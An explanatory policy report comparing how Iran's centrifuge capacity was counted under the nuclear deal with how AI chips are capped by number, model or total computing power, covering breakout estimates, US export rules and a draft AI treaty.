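Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, published by JINSA, estimated a breakout time of 6.5 months, or 4.8 months if Iran first completed the expansion it had announced. They assumed that Iran would put its surplus centrifuges in storage, as in 2016, and reinstall all of them at the start of a breakout. The fleet of February 2022 included 1,024 IR-2ms, each counted as 4.1 IR-1s, 502 IR-4s, each counted as 3.7, and 330 IR-6s, each counted as 5.8. With the surplus IR-1s,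 the stored machines equaled 9,181 IR-1s, nearly twice the capacity left running.

| Step in the breakout | Fleet of February 2022 | After the planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the stored machines | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Make about 590 kg at 3.67 percent | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Rearrange the cascades | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Make about 140 kg at 20 percent | 4.7 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| Make about 28 kg at 90 percent | 1.5 weeks | 1 week |
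| Total | 26.2 weeks | 19.2 weeks |

The published estimates treat a month as four weeks. In calendar months the totals are 6.0 and 4.4.

Three weeks looks much too short for reinstalling everything, because Iran would have to install 146 machines a day, and it averaged 16 a day in its fastest year before the deal. But a slower pace makes less difference than one might expect, because the 5,060 IR-1s could keep enriching in the meantime and Iran would install its best machines first. If the total amount of work stays the same, breakout takes about 6.4 calendar months if Iran adds six cascades a month, and nearly eight if it adds two, the rate Albright assumed in 2015.

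JINSA opposed a return to the deal, and its comparison with the original twelve months exaggerates how much had changed. The official 2015 estimate assumed that the IR-2ms would stay in storage. Albright and Burkhard's method had given seven to eight months even for the original deal when those machines were included. With the IR-2ms counted in both estimates, the advances up to February 2022 had therefore shortened breakout time by perhaps one or two months, and the expansion would shorten it further if it went ahead.

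However, the official assumption was much harder to defend by 2022, because Iran had been using the IR-2m in production since November 2020. Iran had also learned to make the machines in quantity, so it could replace any it gave up.

Misztal and Ruhe wanted Iran to destroy its advanced centrifuges or ship them abroad. That would have removed the quickest way to break out but left Iran's designers and workshops in place. Any increase in breakout time would also have been temporary, because the enrichment plan let capacity grow from January 2026.

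Strategic Simplicity reached a more pessimistic result in 2026 by assuming that Iran started with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium. Its rough model has Iran installing six cascades a month, the pace inspectors had seen in 2025, using machines that each do 6 SWU a year. Every month Iran would add about 6,100 SWU a year of capacity, more than the entire plant the deal allowed. Breakout would take about six to seven months, compared with four to five months if Iran began with the 5,060 IR-1s and 300 kg of enriched uranium.

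A simple formula shows why starting from zero helps so little. If capacity rises steadily by r SWU a year each month and the work needed is W, then

breakout time in months = √(24 × W / r)

Using Strategic Simplicity's figures, W is about 5,700 SWU and the formula gives 4.7 months, before any allowance for delays or rearranging cascades. If two IR-1 cascades are installed a month, as in the 2015 estimates, it gives 20 months. Because the formula takes a square root, an agreement that halved the rate of installation would lengthen the time by only about 40 percent.

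The calculation assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges to install about 28 cascades, or some 4,800 machines, in 4.7 months. Strategic Simplicity acknowledges that Iran may have reached its 2025 pace partly by using up machines it had already made, and that nobody outside Iran knows how many are left. If there are few and the workshops are slow to recover, breakout would take considerably longer.

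### The missing inventory

Before 2021, inspectors could account for Iran's uninstalled centrifuges because they had cameras in the workshops and a numbered list of rotor tubes and bellows.

In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from its centrifuge workshops. After an attack on the Karaj centrifuge factory in June 2021, which Iran called sabotage, it moved some production to an unspecified place at Isfahan. Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022. The agency put back a few cameras in May 2023, but Iran did not let it see what they recorded. In June 2024, France, Germany and the United Kingdom stated that the IAEA "does not know how many centrifuges Iran has" or where they are.

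Inspectors could still count the centrifuges Iran installed at its declared plants, which gives a lower limit on production. Iran Watch compares the machines installed in February 2021 with those installed in May 2025 and concludes that Iran had probably made at least 6,370 IR-2ms, 4,021 IR-4s and 2,954 IR-6s in between. The IR-2m figure may be up to about 480 too high, because Iran still had some of the machines it had stored in 2016. But the method leaves out new machines that replaced broken ones and any that Iran kept elsewhere.

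Iran Watch then supposes that Iran had made 10 percent more advanced centrifuges than it installed, which would be 1,334 extra machines. This is an illustration, not a finding, but the margin is modest for four years without monitoring. At the outputs in the table for May 2025, these machines could do about 5,100 SWU a year, about the same as 5,060 IR-1s at the deal's rate of 1.0. If a new agreement restored the old cap and inspectors underestimated past production by that margin, the unseen machines could double Iran's real capacity.

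Even fewer centrifuges would be enough if Iran started with highly enriched uranium. Iran Watch estimates that a secret plant with 1,044 advanced centrifuges could turn 167 kg of the 60 percent material into fuel for five weapons in about 45 days, once the plant was running. Inspectors did not face this problem when they counted IR-1s under the deal, because they began with a trusted inventory. To rebuild one, they would have to compare production records, purchases of material and surviving parts, and would depend heavily on what Iran chose to show them.

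A cap in SWU would have the same problem. With an agreed output for each model, it would be possible to calculate the capacity of the known machines, but not to tell how many others existed.

### After the strikes

The June 2025 strikes removed most of the capacity in the table but left the number of remaining centrifuges unknown. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso reviewed satellite images of the damage five months later in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. They found the Natanz pilot plant destroyed and thought that American bombs had probably gone straight into the main plant's underground hall. Fordow's tunnel entrances were still filled with earth, and the Karaj factory was in ruins. They judged that Iran could not enrich uranium in any significant manner or make many centrifuges.

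Some machines may have survived. Iran Watch notes that 3,930 of the advanced centrifuges installed in May 2025 were not enriching, and an idle machine is less likely to break when the power fails or the building shakes. Machines that Iran had never installed could have been elsewhere. In June 2025, Eric Brewer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nuclear security organisation, warned that nobody knew where Iran's stockpile of advanced centrifuges was (NTI).

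Iran might also have been able to restart centrifuge assembly in a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, just south of Natanz. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran had said it would assemble several thousand advanced centrifuges a year there. The June 2025 strikes did not visibly damage the complex, and by that November the tunnels seemed close to completion. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in early 2026, so the November assessment is no longer reliable evidence of what is standing.

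The IAEA cannot fill the gap while Iran keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites. In mid-November 2026 it did not know the location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants. Iran told the agency about this plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan. The agency does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material and is "increasingly concerned" about it. Inspectors could not apply even the simplest limit on centrifuges, because they do not know every building where they would have to count them.

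### The proposals of 2026

The 2026 talks between the United States and Iran have concentrated on other quantities. In February, Iran's foreign ministry offered to discuss its enrichment level and stockpile size, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran-US nuclear talks resume*. In May, Iran proposed to freeze enrichment for up to 15 years and then resume it at 3.6 percent, without dismantling its facilities, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Presents US 3-Step Plan* (2026). By June, the negotiators were discussing enrichment limits, the stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections (Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks*, 2026).

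On 17 June, American officials read a 14-point memorandum of understanding to reporters. CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026) describes an end to military operations and permission for Iran to export oil. The two governments would agree on how to deal with the enriched uranium, at a minimum by "down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision. DeCamp's *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* (2026) quotes this clause, which means diluting the uranium inside Iran. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) also presents dilution as the minimum and says that nuclear talks would continue.

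Those talks were to last 60 days and cover a 15- or 20-year halt to enrichment and the dismantling of Iran's nuclear sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach*. Fighting resumed on 8 July, three weeks after the memorandum.

None of the terms made public by early December 2026 limits centrifuges by number, model or SWU. While a complete halt lasts, no centrifuge may enrich, so there is no need to choose a unit for counting them. Inspectors would still have to find the uninstalled machines, and CFR quotes a warning that Iran could spread advanced centrifuges among many small workshops.

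The choice would return as soon as Iran resumed enrichment. Iran's plan to enrich to 3.6 percent is close to the deal's limit on enrichment level, but the reported terms don't limit capacity. Iran could comply with a plant as large as the one it had in May 2025, which had a capacity of 47,600 SWU a year. By the simple calculation, a plant that size could make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium in five or six weeks.

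Later proposals may deal with this, but their contents are secret. Mediators circulated a draft after Iranian negotiators left talks in Doha on 1 November (Reuters' *Iranians have left Doha talks, draft proposal for US deal being circulated*, 2026). By 5 November Iran was reviewing what officials called "concrete proposals" on its nuclear programme, though they gave no specifics (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*). The same day, a senior Iranian official said Tehran had sent Washington its own proposal through Qatar. Iran would discuss it only after the United States had met seven demands (Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026).

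## Counting AI chips by generation or by total computing power

Limits on AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, raise much the same problem as limits on centrifuges. New chips appear every year or two and do several times the work of the old ones, so a cap on the number of chips soon allows more total computing power than it did when it was set. The United States, which has restricted exports of these chips since October 2022, has mostly counted computing power.

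Engineers measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) that a chip performs per second. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. FLOP without the "/s" is an amount of work, such as all the operations used to train a model. FLOP/s is to FLOP as separative capacity is to SWU.

A chip generation is a family of chips that share one basic design. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, announced the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the B200 in 2024, each from a new generation.

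### Total Processing Performance

US export rules rate each chip by its Total Processing Performance (TPP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the same measure and give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second. Each step counts as two operations, because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 does 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, a 16-bit format, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

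Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip's TPP roughly the same whichever number format the maker quotes. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them each second. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so both formats give about the same TPP. The draft treaty also excludes speed gains from sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and lets Nvidia advertise twice the ordinary speed. Anyone comparing an advertised speed with a legal limit has to check whether it includes sparsity, just as anyone comparing SWU figures has to check whether they are for uranium or uranium hexafluoride.

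The rating also determines which chips count at all. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, applies the strictest controls to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. The A100 is just above that, at 4,992. The same controls cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, the TPP per square millimetre of chip, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble the same power from many small, efficient chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 meets neither test, so a country could buy any number of them without using up its allowance.

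### The national allocations of January 2025

The 2025 rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, set ceilings on computing power for most of the world. Companies in 18 allied countries could generally buy advanced chips without a licence. Officials would continue to refuse licences by default for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which BIS could double if the country's government gave security assurances.

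Companies that passed a security review could have a separate, larger allocation in each country. The table gives the main limits as numbers of chips, using Nvidia's ratings.

| Limit | TPP | A100s | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's yearly purchases without a licence | 26,900,000 | 5,400 | 1,700 | 750 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 158,000 | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| One reviewed company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 127,000 | 40,000 | 17,600 |
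| The same company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 1,014,000 | 320,000 | 141,000 |

Measured in H100s, the limits are nearly round numbers. The company allocation rises by 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter after that. Officials probably started with a number of H100s and converted it to TPP, so that a buyer who chose B200s would get fewer chips.

Generations still influenced the size of the allocations. BIS set the company allocations about 12 months, "or one generation", behind the cluster it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, which is why the allocation grows eightfold in two years. The industry was changing so quickly that BIS gave no figures beyond 2027 and planned to review the allocations every year. A cap on total computing power can cover new chips without a change to the text, but its size can still go out of date.

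BIS used percentages instead for reviewed companies based in allied countries. These companies could place no more than 25 percent of their total computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. A percentage does not need updating as chips improve, but it does not limit the absolute amount of computing power.

The allocations covered installed chips, and chips that a country lost, broke or resold no longer counted. The US Bureau of Industry and Security planned to publish running totals, and its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* has a dashboard for the total processing performance (TPP) licensed to each country.

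Buyers and exporters were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Nobody therefore knows whether officials could have kept an accurate count of TPP for most countries.

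### The American rules of 2026

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on chip exports to China and Macau. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. BIS mentions Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X only as examples.

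The H200 is well inside both limits, while the MI325X only just meets the one on TPP. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a data centre contractor, gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. It gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800, which is 1 percent below the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. BIS's summary also restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The policy is therefore close to a list of named models, though BIS wrote it as a performance limit.

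The rule also caps quantity. For any product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers. Because every chip of a given product has the same TPP, this limits the number of chips exported to half the number shipped to American customers. Counting TPP instead of chips would matter only if the cap covered several models together.

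A performance limit also needs consistent wording across laws. In the same week, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the tariff's performance parameters are similar but not identical to those in the export rule. A chip near the limits could fall under one measure and not the other.

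The November 2026 rule counts computing power that customers use remotely. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s or 330 B200s) to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 BIS had treated remote use as outside its export rules. A national cap on installed chips, whether set by generation or by total computing power, would not have counted this rented computing power.

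Linked data centres count as one under the new rule, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

### H100-equivalents in treaty drafts

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to halt development of superintelligent AI. They measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. They chose operations per second because they consider speed the most important property of a chip, and they chose the H100 because others already used it as a standard of comparison. Epoch AI, a research group, also uses H100-equivalents to estimate how much computing power exists.

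Under the draft, any connected group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. By speed alone, the limit would allow 50 A100s, 16 H100s or seven B200s outside such a facility, so a standard server with eight B200s would exceed it.

The draft has a second limit, on memory, to make it harder to train a model across many small, unmonitored groups. No unmonitored group may have more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. The number of chips treated as equivalent to 16 H100s therefore depends on which limit is reached first. The memory limit reduces the number of 80-gigabyte A100s allowed from 50 to 16, and the number of H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each, from 16 to nine.

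The draft separately limits training runs by their total FLOP, prohibiting runs above 10²⁴ and requiring approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10²² operations, assuming the chips run at full rated speed. At half speed it would take two weeks. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take the same chips two years at full speed, so the small groups outside monitoring could not realistically break the ban on their own.

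To support their numerical limits, Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the 1974 treaty capping the size of underground nuclear tests, and the START agreements on nuclear warheads. The naval treaty combined limits on the displacement of warships with a list, by name, of the ships each navy had to scrap. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), takes some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither draft cites the Iran deal as a precedent for these limits, although the deal's negotiators had to make a very similar choice of unit.

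### A cap of 100,000 chips

Suppose a country has 100,000 A100s and agrees to a cap at that level. The agreement could allow 100,000 chips of any type, 100,000 A100s and no other chips, or any chips with the same combined speed of 31.2 million TFLOP/s. The table uses Nvidia's FP16 ratings without sparsity, and its training times are for a run of 10²⁶ operations at half the rated speed.

| Chip | Speed of each (TFLOP/s) | Speed of 100,000 (million TFLOP/s) | Training time with 100,000 | Number allowed under the cap on speed |
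|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 31.2 | 74 days | 100,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 98.9 | 23 days | 31,500 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 225 | 10 days | 13,900 |

If a cap counted chips of any type equally, the country could replace its A100s with B200s and have 7.2 times the computing power. Moving from the IR-1 to the IR-8 would have multiplied Iran's centrifuge capacity by 13, but Iran had to develop its better machines, while a chip buyer only has to order better chips.

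Naming the A100 fixes total computing power for as long as the cap lasts, but it also makes the country keep using inefficient chips. At Nvidia's rated power of 400 watts for an A100 and 1,000 watts for a B200, the 100,000 A100s would draw 40 megawatts, while the 13,900 B200s with the same total speed would draw 14. Spare parts would also become harder to get, because manufacturers switch production to each new generation. Iran had 12,200 IR-1s in storage to use as replacements.

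Model names need definitions because one name can cover chips of different speeds. Nvidia rates the plug-in card version of the H100 at about 756 TFLOP/s, roughly a quarter below the 989 of the main version, so Scher and colleagues specify the main version, the "H100 SXM". "One chip" also needs a definition, since a B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in a single package.

The cap on total computing speed gives the country the most freedom, and the total can't rise when the country modernises its chips. But the cap relies on the assumption that a TFLOP/s is worth the same on every chip.

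### Rated and achieved performance

Chips in use fall well short of their ratings, as centrifuges did in full cascades. Meta reported in 2024 that the H100s training its largest Llama 3 model, up to 16,384 of them, achieved 38 to 43 percent of their rated FP16 speed. The loss depends on the chip and the task, so the parties could not correct for it just by setting the cap a little higher or lower.

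Memory bandwidth often limits how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity can be used. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it has to do nearly 300 operations on each byte to use its full capacity. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, the chip reads the model's weights for every word or part of a word and does only about one operation per byte in 16-bit format, so most of its capacity is idle. Operators use more of it by serving many users at once, but memory bandwidth often remains the bottleneck.

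For tasks of this kind, the three fleets allowed under the cap on speed are far from equal. The 100,000 80-gigabyte A100s have a combined memory bandwidth of about 204,000 terabytes a second, compared with about 106,000 for the 31,500 H100s and 111,000 for the 13,900 B200s. A country that replaced its A100s with either newer chip under the cap would keep its arithmetic speed but lose almost half its memory bandwidth.

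Chipmakers can also design a chip to score low on the measure a rule uses. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with a speed of 148 TFLOP/s, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below one of BIS's thresholds, 2,400. Its TPP is 0.15 times the H100's, but its memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second is higher, so it can generate text faster than the H100. The January 2026 rule would be harder to satisfy in this way because it limits memory bandwidth separately.

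The number format affects how quickly a chip reaches a limit on total operations. Scher and colleagues count each 8-bit operation in a training run as a full operation, whereas TPP gives it half the weight of a 16-bit one. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week in FP16 but in under four days in an 8-bit format, although they count as 16 H100-equivalents in both cases. The stricter count makes sense if developers can train good models in 8-bit formats, because giving those operations half weight would let developers perform twice as many under the same limit.

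Links between chips matter most in training, where thousands of chips have to exchange results continually and the fast ones wait for the slow ones. A total of the chips' ratings doesn't reflect this. A hundred thousand chips in one well-connected building have the same total TPP as the same chips scattered over a thousand offices, but only the chips in the building can train a very large model efficiently. Scher and colleagues address this by counting chips as one group if they share a site, if the links between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same task.

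Software is harder to put into a definition. Better programs can keep more of a chip's circuits busy, so existing chips may do more useful work each year without any change an inspector could see. Iran could likewise have gotten more work out of its existing IR-1 centrifuges, although the machine's mechanics limited the possible gain.

### A fixed rating for each model

One answer is to give each chip model an agreed rating, as the deal's measuring procedure rated the IR-1 at 1.0 SWU a year. TPP already works this way. Agreeing on the figures should be much easier than it was for centrifuges, because a government can buy a commercial chip and measure it, while nobody outside Iran could test an IR-2m.

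The January 2026 rule includes a check of this kind. Before each shipment is exported, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of its own choosing. It confirms the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, and link speed. The exporter must also explain any change in the model's specifications since launch, which makes it harder to sell a stronger chip under an old name.

These tests would need to establish what the hardware can do, not just how it performs during the test. A maker could use software to hold a chip below a limit, and a buyer might later find a way to remove it. The JINSA task force raised a similar objection to slowed centrifuges, that Iran could switch them back.

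Remeasuring chips at intervals could take account of better software, but somebody would have to choose the test. An A100 is worth 0.32 of an H100 by arithmetic speed and 0.61 by memory bandwidth, and each party would favour the test that let it keep more chips. If a programmer found a way to run chips faster, their owner might also have to disconnect some of them, and so would have little reason to publish such improvements. Iran would have had a similar incentive to score badly under the deal's conversion rule.

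A better arrangement would probably rate each model on its hardware when it first goes on sale, and retest it only if the maker changes the hardware or its built-in software. The parties could then adjust the cap to allow for general progress in software. They would still need a second limit on memory, because no single rating covers both training and everyday use well.

### The best case for each unit

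Counting chips regardless of type requires the least technical agreement. Inspectors need serial numbers and a rule for what counts as one chip. That may be enough for a freeze of a few months, when few owners could replace their equipment. Over several years it would fail, because a buyer could multiply its computing power by replacing its chips on the normal upgrade cycle.

Limiting a country to a named older chip is most useful when the main fear is a hidden facility. Secretly assembling 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 31,700 A100s but only 4,400 B200s, and the B200s would need less space and electricity in total. A country barred from newer chips would have fewer of them to divert. The argument against allowing advanced centrifuges at Natanz was similar, except that Iran would also have gained experience manufacturing them, which a buyer of finished chips would not.

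If a list forbids named chip models, each new chip is legal until officials add it, and they would always be behind because a new generation comes out every year or two. A list of permitted models, like the deal's, excludes new chips automatically, but it becomes more burdensome each year, and owners will press for newer equipment. A permitted list would work best with a short expiry date or a firm schedule for adding models.

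For a long agreement, total computing power seems the best of the three. It covers chips from any maker, including ones not yet designed, and allows owners to replace old equipment. It can also use the same inventory as the other two. The register that Scher and colleagues propose would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every large group, and anyone with the agreed ratings could calculate the total from it. Chips missing from the register would escape a cap in any unit, just as centrifuges from unmonitored workshops would have escaped the limits in Iran.

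A fixed cap on computing power becomes less restrictive over time in a way that a cap on enrichment capacity does not. Making one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, however good the centrifuges are. But the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls as researchers improve their methods, so the same cap on FLOP/s permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better methods for this reason. Their draft also lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.
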